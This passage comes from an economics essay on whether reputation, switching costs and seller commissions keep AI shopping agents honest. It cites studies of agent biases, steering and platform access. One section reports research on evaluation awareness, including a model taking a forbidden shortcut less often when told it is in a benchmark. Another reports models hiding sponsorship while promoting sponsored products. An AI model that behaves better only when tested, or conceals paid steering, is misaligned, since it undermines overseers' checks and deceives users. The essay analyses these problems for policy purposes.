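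For this reason, Klein and Leffler conclude that reliable service will generally cost more than the perfectly competitive price. Under the condition, the provider must earn at least $4.04 a month above cost if q is 5 per cent, and at least $20.20 if q is 1 per cent. A rival could offer the same agent at a premium of $3, but customers who knew these numbers would refuse, because at that price the rival would earn more by cheating. Few households are likely to work this out, and the lower price is the only part of the offer that everyone can see.

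The premium need not make providers rich, because they may spend it on winning customers. A margin of $4.04 a month is worth about $400 today, and providers may spend that much on each customer. In Shapiro's model, newcomers sell at a loss until they have a reputation, and the later premium repays them. Klein and Leffler similarly treat advertising as a sign that a seller will probably deliver what it promised. A provider that has spent heavily on its brand, or given away six months of service, recovers the money only if customers stay.

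Honesty is harder to sustain when customers leave for reasons unrelated to quality or blame honest agents for bad luck. If 5 per cent of customers leave every month for unrelated reasons, the future business in the $10 example shrinks from $990 to about $158, and a 5 per cent chance of detection no longer deters cheating. If customers wrongly drop an honest provider in 2 per cent of months and drop a cheating one in 5 per cent, cheating raises the monthly risk of being dropped by only 3 percentage points. The expected loss from cheating falls to about $10, half of what the provider gains by cheating.

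The gain from cheating may be rising too. The French competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined the sector in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the opinion cites an estimate by the consultancy EY that organising a complex task cost an agent $1.20 on average in 2026, while a single response cost 4 cents in 2023. At $1.20 a task, a provider that skips the work on 17 tasks saves about $20. The regulator also notes that the main agents have free versions. Losing a free user may even save the provider money, unless she brings in revenue some other way or might have upgraded.

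In a survey of how people enforce incomplete contracts, the economist MacLeod finds that the efficiency of repeat purchase depends heavily on the kind of good. In many situations, paying for performance or improving the law would work better. For a pure credence good, q is close to zero, so the condition fails at almost any price a customer would pay.

### What users miss

The French regulator also ran an experiment that gives some idea of how much of an agent's work a shopper can see. Between 20 and 30 May 2026, its staff put 550 questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through the interfaces that software developers use. In 350 of them a shopper wanted to buy something, and the other 200 were follow-ups about completing the purchase. The questions covered electronics, household appliances, hotels and transport. The staff then compared the websites each agent had consulted with those it cited.

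PPC Land reports that ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 87.4 per cent of the questions about what to buy, but cited it in 1.0 per cent of its answers. For Wikipedia, the figures were 32.0 and 3.5 per cent. Gemini's answers contained no citations in the text, and only the accompanying data listed its sources. The two agents also drew on different parts of the web. For questions about completing a purchase, Gemini consulted the price-comparison site Idealo 87.0 per cent of the time and the retailer Cdiscount 62.5 per cent, far more often than ChatGPT consulted any site for those questions.

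A shopper reading ChatGPT's answer could not have known how often it had looked at Reddit posts. The advice may still be good, since good human advisers also read more than they cite. The regulator calls the results illustrative and says they are not statistically significant. The test covered only recommendations, because agents that complete purchases were not yet available in France, and it compared the agents' sources rather than the quality of their advice.

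In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested agents' choices by building a mock online shop that showed eight products and asking agents to pick one for a typical person. The eight product categories ranged from toothpaste to washing machines. When the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheaper one about 9 per cent of the time. When one listing instead had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick it 28.7 per cent of the time.

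The researchers then randomly varied positions, prices, ratings and badges across 500 versions of the page for each category. They fitted a standard model of choice in which each feature adds to or subtracts from a product's appeal. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row added 1.224, while price subtracted 1.623 times its natural logarithm. A product in the top row could therefore cost e^(1.224/1.623), or about 2.1, times as much as the same product in the bottom row and be equally attractive. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the top row was worth a price increase of only about 17 per cent, but an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised a product's chance of being chosen by Gemini from 10 to 42.6 per cent. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effect.

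Researchers needed thousands of randomised trials to find these biases, but a household sees only one purchase at a time. Suppose an agent misses the cheapest of several identical products 9 per cent of the time, and the household double-checks one purchase in ten. The household will then catch a mistake in 0.9 per cent of its purchases. If it buys once a month, q is below the 1 per cent at which the provider in the $10 example decides to cheat.

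Sellers are better placed to learn what an agent tends to choose, because they can watch their sales. Allouah and colleagues gave a second AI agent the market shares of all eight products and asked it to rewrite the description of one, without inventing any features. A single rewrite raised that product's share by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but the most successful added 23.6 points.

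These were 2025 models, and newer ones generally made fewer mistakes in the simple tests, so the exact figures are probably out of date. The mock shop had no product pages to read, and the researchers did not test human shoppers for comparison. Still, the biases persisted when agents received a plain list of products instead of a web page. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025), a simulated market where customers' agents deal with businesses' agents, the buying agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which favoured fast replies over good ones. People also don't seem to notice when their agent is worse than someone else's, judging by users in the Project Deal experiment.

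### Trials that an agent can recognise

A company buying agents for a thousand employees can run its own tests, which a household can't. To be 95 per cent sure that an agent goes wrong in fewer than 1 per cent of purchases, the company needs about 300 trial purchases without a failure. It can afford that many, but the calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in trials as it will at work.

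Evidence from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, makes this assumption doubtful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people catch misbehaving agents are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), calls an agent monitorable to the extent that it can be caught when it does something undesirable, which is very nearly q. Taylor and colleagues say some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

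One obstacle is that models increasingly consider whether they are being tested. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 per cent of runs in one AISI test before its release, according to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

A model can consider that it may be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with the same models in comparable situations in real use. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, whereas models that behave well only when someone is checking would be expected to do better in the tests. Telling a model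 that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its performance substantially, and telling it something false about the test's purpose made its performance worse.

An informal experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large change in the more worrying direction, towards better behaviour under test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs of a task designed to tempt it. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and used a single task for this comparison, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result need not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added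 line announced a test and also gave the model a good idea of what the test was about.

If shopping agents behaved like this, a company would find 7 shortcuts per hundred purchases in its trial, and its employees would then get 34 per hundred in everyday use. Nobody has shown that they do. But a buyer testing an agent's honesty should probably avoid a test that looks like one. A batch of last month's real orders would be harder for the agent to recognize as a test.

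The size of the problem is hard to judge from outside. When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2, it found internal signs in 43 per cent of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, an earlier model. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result, or even in which direction. Without that information, a customer can't adjust a trial score to account for the effect.

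Providers have better information than customers because they can also watch their agents at work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring in training and deployment, and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Customers see little of this unless the provider publishes it, but they can check real purchases after the agent has made them. The agent cannot recognise such an audit while it is working, because the audit has not begun, although it may behave better if it expects one.

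### Second opinions, reviews and shared records

Defenders of competition can reply that agents themselves make it cheaper to raise q. Suppose a comparison agent rechecks one in twenty of the household's purchases and catches half of the bad ones it checks. Then q is 2.5 per cent, enough to keep the provider in the $10 example honest. If each check costs 50 cents, the household pays an average of 2.5 cents a purchase. In the price-war example, where honesty requires a q of just over 10 per cent, the agent would have to recheck about one purchase in five, and the average cost would still be only about 10 cents a purchase.

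Checking one agent against a second works best where there is a clear right answer, such as the lowest price for a given machine. If the products differ, the two agents may disagree without either being wrong. The second agent may also share the first one's faults. Two agents built on the same model could both prefer whichever product is listed first, and the household would take their agreement as confirmation.

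The checker can at least have a different job from the agent it checks. *Preference Is Not Permission (2026)* examines when a shopping agent should buy without asking. In its experiments, the main agent is told to complete the purchase and not to disturb the user unless truly necessary. A cheaper model sees only the shopper's stated concern and the product information. If it judges that information insufficient, the system lets the main agent do no more than ask for confirmation. The checking model isn't told to finish the purchase, which removes one reason it might overlook a gap in the evidence. Each request for confirmation also gives the household a chance to notice the agent's poor judgement, which the household loses if it asks not to be disturbed.

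Reviews raise q by spreading what one customer finds out. If everyone who catches a cheating agent persuades three others to leave, a q of 1 per cent has nearly the effect of 4 per cent, and the provider's expected loss rises from $9.90 to about $39. But customers can review only what they have seen. They will give one star for a late delivery, but may give five for a machine that cost $40 too much if they don't notice the overcharge.

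Pooling data on what agents buy would reveal more than pooling customers' opinions of the purchases. Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards that show how each agent responds to price, position, ratings and badges. The dashboards would not rank the agents, because shopping has no single correct answer, but a household that cares about price could pick an agent that gives it a lot of weight. They would need frequent updating, because an agent's behavior can change while its name stays the same. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row.

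Hadfield and Koh consider what a shared record of agents' conduct would require. People and firms have legal identities, which let a credit agency link borrowers to their past defaults. AI agents have no equivalent, so without registration a provider could withdraw an agent with a bad record and bring it back under a new name.

It is also unclear how long a record should last. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that once broke a contract, perhaps by accident, should stay on a blacklist for ever. Permanent records can also lead customers to choose a few agents with long, favourable histories, even when a newcomer is better. Erasing old records would help newcomers, but it would also lower the expected cost of cheating. In the $10 example with q at 5 per cent, suppose customers return once a bad mark expires. If the mark lasts two years, cheating costs the provider only $10.60 on average,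 so the provider cheats. The mark would have to last 52 months to deter cheating.

Agents might also delete or falsify their records. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 model by Pei in which members of a community can manipulate the records of their own conduct. In the model, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived members but can survive among those who stay for a moderate time. This is hard to reconcile with the simple reputation condition, in which a longer future always makes honesty more attractive.

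Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility of letting agents trade their records, which would create a market for reputations. A provider about to close would then have a reason to stay honest, because it could sell its reputation. The buyer might be a careful newcomer that wants to avoid years of selling at a loss to build its own, or it might be a careless one. Customers who cannot judge the agent's work would be slow to notice that the reputation had a new owner.

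## How easily customers can change agents

Second opinions and shared records can help a household discover careless work, but they achieve little if the household then decides that changing agents is too much trouble. A customer's switching cost is what she loses in money, time, data or convenience by changing providers.

### How much a customer will put up with

Suppose an agent leaves a household L dollars a month worse off than the best rival would, through a higher fee or poorer purchases, and the household expects this to continue. Changing agents costs s dollars, once. If δ is again the value today of a dollar that arrives next month, the cost of staying is

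L + δL + δ²L + … = L / (1 − δ)

The household stays as long as this is no more than s, so it will tolerate a permanent loss of up to

(1 − δ)s

a month. If s is $300 and δ is 0.99, the limit is $3. A household that values its time at $30 an hour could easily face such a cost. It might spend six hours teaching a new agent its preferences and two hours reconnecting its accounts, and lose old conversations worth $60 to it. A provider with a million customers like this could take $3 million a month from them without losing one, even if they all knew exactly what it was doing.

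The limit is higher if the household doubts that moving will help. If it sees only an even chance that the rival is better, the limit is $6 a month. The limit also rises, to about $14 a month, if the household expects to replace its agent in two years, because it then has only 24 months to recover the $300. Rapid progress in AI may make providers compete for customers more often, but it also lets them treat customers worse in between without losing them.

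Switching costs tend to grow with use. If each month of learning adds $10 to the switching cost s, the provider can take 10 cents more each month than the month before, and a household that compares today's loss with today's cost of leaving will never find it worth leaving. A household that foresaw all the increases would leave early if it could find a provider that wouldn't do the same.

### Paying customers back in advance

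The standard reply is that providers compete for the right to exploit customers later. Overcharging a household by $3 a month forever is worth $300 today, so rival providers should be willing to spend up to $300 to sign it up. A household that gets $300 worth of free service and then overpays by $3 a month breaks even. Paul Klemperer developed the theory of such markets from the 1980s, and in a 2007 survey he and Joseph Farrell called the pattern "bargains then ripoffs".

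The repayment can fall short for several reasons. A provider will return no more than it expects to gain, which may be much less than the customer loses. Suppose skipping part of a search costs the household $3 a month but saves the provider only $1 in computing. If the provider's future gain is worth $100, the household's loss is worth $300, so the household ends up $200 worse off even if it gets the whole gain back. Providers also don't have to bid for a customer who uses the agent that came with her phone. Many agents already have free versions, so a provider could offer new customers a better price only by paying them to sign up, which would attract many people who wanted only the payment. The provider may instead spend the money on advertising, which does not repay customers. And if old and new customers pay the same price, a provider with many old ones may prefer to keep the price high.

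Farrell and Klemperer concluded that competition for new customers can adequately replace competition for existing ones, but that switching costs more often soften competition. They favoured policies that make rival products compatible. Market discipline faces a further difficulty because even full repayment does not make an agent more careful. The household may have been fairly compensated for bad service in its third year and still receive that bad service.

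In April 2026, Anthropic moved its business subscribers from flat fees to a subscription plus usage charges, according to the French competition regulator's opinion (Autorité de la concurrence, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026*, 2026). Some companies found that their AI bills could double or triple. The regulator accepts that providers may need such charges to cover the rising cost of running agents. It adds that attracting firms with low prices, then raising prices once they have built agents into their work, could be an abuse. The higher bills alone don't show whether Anthropic was covering rising costs or raising prices on customers it had attracted with low ones.

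### What ties a customer to an agent

Most of the costs of leaving an agent come from the things that make it useful:

| What the customer has | What leaving involves |
|---|---|
| Stored conversations and project instructions | Losing them or copying them across |
| Preferences the agent has learned | Explaining and correcting them again |
| Connected accounts and permissions | Granting access to each one again |
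| Workflows that staff have built around the agent | Rebuilding them and retraining the staff |
| An agent built into a phone or office program | Finding another, which may have less access to the device |

Companies may also need new security approvals, and some have contracts that run for several years.

Many people and firms avoid full dependence on one agent by using several. Free versions make this cheap, and a specialised agent may do one job better than a general one. A household that already has a second agent can move a task to it without closing its account with the first. But the Autorité de la concurrence points out that having two agents does not make them interchangeable, because one may have much more information about the household than the other.

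Providers have begun to help customers switch to their own agents. In March 2026 Anthropic promoted a tool for transferring what another agent has learned to its agent, Claude. The user pastes a request supplied by Claude into the old agent, then copies the answer into Claude. Google added a similar feature to Gemini in France that spring. If such a tool saved the household five of its six hours of teaching, s would fall from $300 to $150, and the loss the household tolerates would fall to $1.50 a month.

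These tools depend on the agent that the customer is leaving. Its provider could instruct it to refuse the request, and a customer who gets an answer may not notice what it leaves out. The tools are also designed for a single move, so they do little for someone who wants two agents to share an up-to-date record of her preferences. The customer would also still have to reconnect accounts such as her bank account, since a written summary doesn't do that.

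### What 84 per cent measures

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84 per cent of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower, a company that tracks the use of apps and websites. The French opinion took this figure from a news report and does not state whether it measures users, visits or something else. The opinion also uses "AI agent" for ordinary chatbots, so the figure is weak evidence of who supplies agents that complete purchases.

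A high market share doesn't show that customers are stuck. According to the same news report's headline, ChatGPT had lost its majority of the market for the first time. Google reported more than 900 million monthly users for Gemini in May 2026, up from 400 million a year before. Whether existing users are switching or new users are choosing differently, the leader faces pressure. Three providers whose customers could leave for free would face more discipline than thirty whose customers each faced a $300 switching cost.

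The French regulator finds that entering this market is easier than growing in it. A newcomer doesn't need to train a model, because it can pay to use someone else's or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public. Amazon's cloud service offers more than 100 models. Even Amazon and Apple use other companies' models in some of their assistants.

A newcomer that rents its model depends on a supplier that may also be a competitor. The supplier can raise its price or change how the model behaves, and governments can restrict access to it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, but a French company that had built its agent on either model would have had to find a substitute at once.

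Growth is harder mainly because established companies already have the users. Google can have Gemini preinstalled on Android phones, which more than seven in ten French smartphone owners use. Microsoft puts Copilot into Word and Excel, and Meta puts Meta AI into WhatsApp. A built-in agent often has better access to a user's calendar, messages and documents than an outside one, and it learns from this use. A large company can also more easily afford the computing costs, which rise with every task.

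OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless became leading providers without controlling a phone operating system or an office suite. They benefited from the lack of direct network effects, which make a product more useful to each person as others join. People join a messaging service because their friends use it, but a shopping agent doesn't find better products for someone just because their neighbours use it too. Agents do have indirect network effects, because more users provide more data for improving the agent and attract shops and software firms that want to connect to it.

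### How worrying is the concentration?

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a competition policy research centre, gave the regulator a more optimistic view during its consultation. It argued that network effects are weaker than on older platforms, that new companies keep attracting money, and that agents are specialising instead of converging on one winner. Market shares can understate competition in such an industry, so ICLE prefers to assess investment, innovation and whether small firms can raise capital. It warned that regulators who act too early may misjudge which companies will have lasting power.

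ICLE and the French regulator agree about network effects, but they draw different conclusions from continued entry. Investment is an ambiguous sign because investors will fund a company they expect to build a better agent, but also one they expect to lock customers in. If they expect companies to offer bargains first and ripoffs later, they should spend most heavily in the bargain phase.

Falling prices are more reassuring for customers. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Switching costs let a provider charge more than its rivals, but only up to a point. If a rival cuts the price of an equally good agent from $20 a month to $12, a provider whose customers each face a $300 switching cost can charge $15 but not $20. Customers' total bills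 may still rise, because an agent can use up to 1,000 times as much text as an ordinary chatbot request, according to one estimate cited in the French opinion.

Open-weight models add another check on suppliers. The best ones now come close to the leading private models and often beat earlier versions of them. A company that runs its own copy doesn't have to accept a supplier's price rise or an overnight change in the model's behaviour. But running one takes computing power and skilled staff, so most households would have to rely on another company to do it, and that company would be their new provider.

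The French regulator wants customers to be able to change agents without losing significant information or functions. It asks the industry to make data portable and to let outside agents work with large companies' other products. It also wants competition authorities to check that people can really choose an alternative to the agent built into their device. These recommendations are not binding. The regulator would rather use existing law than write new rules, though companies told it that European laws on digital markets and data had not yet consistently made services work together.

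Existing law may also cover only some providers. ICLE notes that the European Union's Digital Markets Act covers AI features inside a designated company's main services, but may not cover a stand-alone agent, even a popular one. A portability rule under that act could help people leave an agent built into Google's services but not help them leave ChatGPT.

### Agents that cannot get in

A customer may also stay because only her present agent can reach a service she uses. That cost recurs every month. If the service is worth a dollars a month to her, the loss she tolerates rises to

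(1 − δ)s + a

If s is $300 and a is $8, the limit rises from $3 to $11 a month. A perfect tool for moving her history would lower it only to $8. She could keep the old agent for that service and use a new one for everything else, but then neither would have data on all her spending. The firm that controls the service can therefore weaken competition between agents without improving its own agent.

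In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to shut rival general-purpose assistants out of WhatsApp's business service. Companies could still use AI there for tasks such as customer support. Meta said that general chatbots were outside the service's purpose and expensive to support. In December the Italian competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms. According to PPC Land, Meta then replaced the ban with fees, and the European Commission found in April 2026 that the fees had the same practical effect. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore rivals' access while it investigates whether Meta broke the law.

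ICLE puts much weight on whether rivals have ways to reach people other than WhatsApp. ChatGPT and Perplexity do, but smaller assistants such as Luzia and Zapia have no comparable channels. Access to WhatsApp, which has three billion users, probably matters most to newcomers that can enter the market easily but struggle to grow.

Amazon and Perplexity are in a dispute over an AI agent's access to Amazon's shop. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an agent that buys things there for its user. In October 2025 Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop this, and in March 2026 a federal court in California temporarily barred the agent. Amazon says it must be able to identify and monitor agents to protect its customers' data and their experience of the site. Perplexity says Amazon is protecting its advertising revenue.

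A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted the ban on 4 August. It thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer-hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. In the court's view, the user is the one who accesses the site. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court saying that a ban "would impair consumer choice". Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Perplexity's agent was then free to shop on Amazon, though the ruling did not end the lawsuit.

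*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports a ruling on a temporary ban and Amazon's chances of winning under hacking laws. The ruling did not order Amazon to make its shop usable by agents, and it does not go as far as Rijo's conclusion that no statute lets retailers bar such agents. Amazon has used technical measures to block agents from Google, Meta and OpenAI. A household that switches to an agent Amazon blocks would still have to do its Amazon shopping some other way.

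### Rival standards for shopping

Agents also need a practical way to connect to the shops that accept them. If each of ten agents needs a separate connection to each of 1,000 shops, engineers have to build 10,000 connections. With one common protocol, or set of technical rules, each agent and shop needs to adapt only once, which makes 1,010 adaptations. A new agent gains most, because it can reach every participating shop on its first day.

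Anthropic's Model Context Protocol does this for connections between agents and software in general. It is open source and has belonged to a foundation within the non-profit Linux Foundation since late 2025. Shopping has two main protocols. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. To use it, a shop has to apply, send regular copies of its catalogue and build the connections that let an agent order and pay. Google launched the Universal Commerce Protocol in January 2026 with partners including Shopify, Walmart and Visa. A shop using it publishes a file that agents can read directly, listing the services and payment methods it offers.

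Neither Google's protocol nor OpenAI's had become the standard by the summer. PPC Land cites a May 2026 scan of more than three million websites that found only 26 using Google's. But Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe have joined the council that steers Google's protocol, so it may spread faster. In Walmart's early trial of OpenAI's protocol, checkout inside ChatGPT reportedly produced sales at about a third of the rate of links to Walmart's own site.

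Both protocols are open source, so anyone may use them, but a dominant company that controls changes could still add requirements that suit its own agent, or leave outside agents with an older version that works less well. The French regulator therefore wants the industry to develop and maintain shopping standards openly, without any dominant company in control. If two systems are incompatible, shops may support only the one that brings more customers, which would favour agents that are already popular.

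Even a universal shopping protocol would remove only some of the obstacles to changing agents. It could bring *a* down towards zero by opening every participating shop to every agent, but the household would still have to teach its new agent not to buy reconditioned machines.

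## What happens when sellers pay the agent's provider

Even a household that can change agents freely may find that every provider also earns money from shops. A provider then has a reason for steering, which means directing a principal to the option that pays the provider rather than the one that is best for the principal. Estate agents and financial advisers face the same temptation when sellers pay them commissions.

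### One agent, several paymasters

*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies an agent whose action affects several parties who want different things. Each party independently announces what it will pay for each possible outcome, and the agent then decides what to do. In equilibrium, the parties together pay no more than they need to for the action the agent takes, because any one of them can cancel out the others' offers and substitute a cheaper package. The action itself may still be a poor one, especially if the parties can't observe the agent's work.

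That paper leaves out bribes, but Bernheim and Whinston (1986) discuss kickbacks in a companion article. There they describe a policymaker open to influence as "auctioning off a complex action choice".

An agent that buys washing machines could hold a similar auction. Suppose a household would be $50 better off with machine A, after paying for it, and $46 better off with machine B. Seller A would make a profit of $5 on the sale and Seller B a profit of $8. If only the sellers bid for the agent's choice, Seller B wins by offering slightly more than $5. Yet machine A would produce a larger total gain for the household and the sellers, $55 compared with $54. If the household could add the extra $4 it gains from machine A to Seller A's bid, the combined bid could go up to $9 and beat Seller B's maximum of $8. But a household that pays a flat monthly fee pays the agent's provider the same amount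 whichever machine the agent chooses, so the $4 doesn't affect the result.

A provider may care about the household's gain anyway. Let λ be the value it puts on each dollar of that gain, and suppose that Seller B pays a $6 commission while Seller A pays nothing. The household gains $50 from A and $46 from B, so choosing A is worth 50λ to the provider and choosing B is worth 46λ + 6. The provider steers the household to B whenever λ is below 1.5. Even a provider that valued the household's dollars as much as its own (λ = 1) would choose B, because their combined gain is $52 from B and only $50 from A. The household would still be $4 worse off with B, because the provider keeps the commission.

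For a company with no feelings about its customers, λ comes from the risk of losing them. If each dollar of loss raises the chance that the household finds out and leaves by h, and its future business is worth V, then

λ = h × V

In the earlier example of a provider that earns $10 a month from a customer, V was $990. The provider steers if h is 0.1 percentage points (λ = 0.99) but recommends A if h is 0.2 points (λ = 1.98). With h still at 0.2 points, a price war that cuts V to $198 lowers λ to about 0.4. High switching costs also lower λ by making households less likely to leave.

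### When sellers bid against each other

Seller A can try to keep its customers by offering the provider a commission too. If A offers its entire $5 profit, B has to respond, but even if B offers all of its $8, its commission is only $3 higher than A's. The provider then steers customers to B only if λ is below 0.75. The advice is less biased than before, although the provider earns more from each sale.

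Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, work out this kind of contest in full. An adviser knows the probability x that product A suits a customer better than product B, and the customer doesn't. The sellers pay commissions f_A and f_B. The adviser also loses w when the customer buys the wrong product, perhaps through a fine, a guilty conscience or lost business. She recommends A whenever x is at least

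x* = 1/2 − (f_A − f_B) / (2w)

If A pays $4 more than B and w is $20, she recommends A whenever it has at least a 40 per cent chance of being the better product. If w is $8, a 25 per cent chance is enough. Only the difference between the commissions matters in this formula, so she gives the same advice when both sellers pay $10,000 as when neither pays anything.

Each seller's commission gives the other a reason to pay more, which Ottaviani calls "a race to the top" in Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* (2011). Commissions are highest when the adviser cares least, because a dollar of commission then changes more recommendations. Suppose the sellers have equal costs, each makes $30 on a sale before paying the adviser, and every value of x is equally likely. With hidden commissions, each seller pays $30 − w, so commissions rise from $10 to $22 as w falls from $20 to $8.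 The advice stays unbiased at every level of w because the opposite biases cancel out, as with the two drug companies' advisers. But when w is $8, the adviser collects most of the sellers' profits.

Disclosure always lowers commissions in this model, because customers who see a higher commission trust the recommendation less and will pay less for the product. A seller that raises a hidden commission gains customers without cutting its price. Whether lower commissions are an improvement depends on the sellers' costs and on how much the adviser cares about suitability. A seller with lower costs earns more on each sale, so it pays a higher commission and wins more customers. This is efficient up to a point, because its product costs less to make. Disclosure cuts the low-cost seller's commission more than its rival's, which shifts customers to the rival. That makes things worse if the adviser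 cares a lot about suitability, because the low-cost seller already has too few customers when commissions are hidden. It helps if the adviser cares little, because the low-cost seller has too many customers when commissions are hidden.

By this reasoning, disclosure is most useful for agents whose users can't detect steering, since their providers have little to lose by steering them. But the model measures the combined gains to customers, sellers and the adviser. Customers in the model know that the adviser may be biased, and sellers charge the most that customers will pay given the advice. Customers therefore expect to gain nothing from the purchase with or without disclosure, and any improvement goes to the sellers and the adviser.

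*A Model of Biased Intermediation* (Alexandre de Cornière and Greg Taylor, 2019) gives another reason why biased advice need not hurt customers. The effect depends on how the favoured seller makes its money. If the seller earns more per customer by raising its price, guaranteed recommendations let it offer a worse deal. But if it competes by investing in quality, the extra customers make that investment more worthwhile, and customers may get a better product than they would with impartial advice. If an agent steers people to one hotel chain, for example, the chain could respond by charging more for the same rooms or by renovating them.

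### Whether shoppers notice

These theories assume that customers who learn about a commission take it into account. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this assumption on 2,012 regular readers of e-books. Each participant browsed a real catalogue and chose a book to receive. The researchers had secretly labelled a random fifth of the books "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading chatbots.

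| How the sponsored books were promoted | Participants who chose one | Accuracy at naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placed first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

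Placement alone had little effect, but persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled sales of sponsored books compared with the search page. The labels and warning did not change people's choices by a statistically significant amount. Many participants could not name the promoted books even when the books were labelled. When the chatbot persuaded openly but without labels, only 22.3 per cent of participants reported any bias.

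Participants could also swap their book for $1. Those a chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as the others. When the researchers then revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept the book fell by only about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group. Since the sponsored titles were selected at random, people may not have lost much by choosing them. The experiment shows how easily a chatbot can redirect a choice, but it provides much less evidence about how much harm a chatbot would do if sellers of inferior products paid it to promote them.

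Models will also steer users when a company tells them to. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) describes tests of 23 models by Wu and colleagues (2026). Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Some promoted payday loans when the system prompt, the hidden instructions from the business running the chatbot, told them to.

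A user may be able to undo this kind of steering with a short prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats the experiments on twelve models and finds that a user's prompt of about thirty tokens (word fragments) removes the preference for sponsored products in all of them. Harmful products are an exception, because comparing a payday loan with similar loans doesn't protect someone who shouldn't take one. The remedy also requires the user to suspect steering and read the answer, and a household that has told its agent to buy a machine by Friday would do neither. A prompt that overrides hidden instructions also might not override a preference that the provider had trained into the model.

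Outsiders have trouble measuring steering in commercial AI assistants because recommendations vary so much even without it. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,536 AI answers to product questions. ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference in 79 per cent of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7 per cent for Gemini and 2 per cent for the AI summaries in Google Search. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a request. If a seller's payment raised a product's share of recommendations from 40 to 60 per cent, an auditor would need roughly a hundred answers from before the payment and a hundred from after to have a good chance of detecting the change.

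### Accurate rankings that leave shoppers worse off

A provider's income can work against its users even without steering. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model a shopping platform whose AI knows exactly what each shopper wants and ranks products without regard to commissions. The model has three products, A, B and C, in descending order of quality. The platform hosts two and takes a share of their sales, while the third is sold elsewhere. Without AI, shoppers see only the two hosted products, but with it they can get all three.

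An AI assistant shows each shopper the two best products for her and lets her choose, while an AI agent picks the best one and asks her only to approve the purchase. The difference matters because people comparing two products tend to give too much weight to whatever stands out. If the prices differ proportionally more than the qualities do, shoppers focus on price and undervalue quality.

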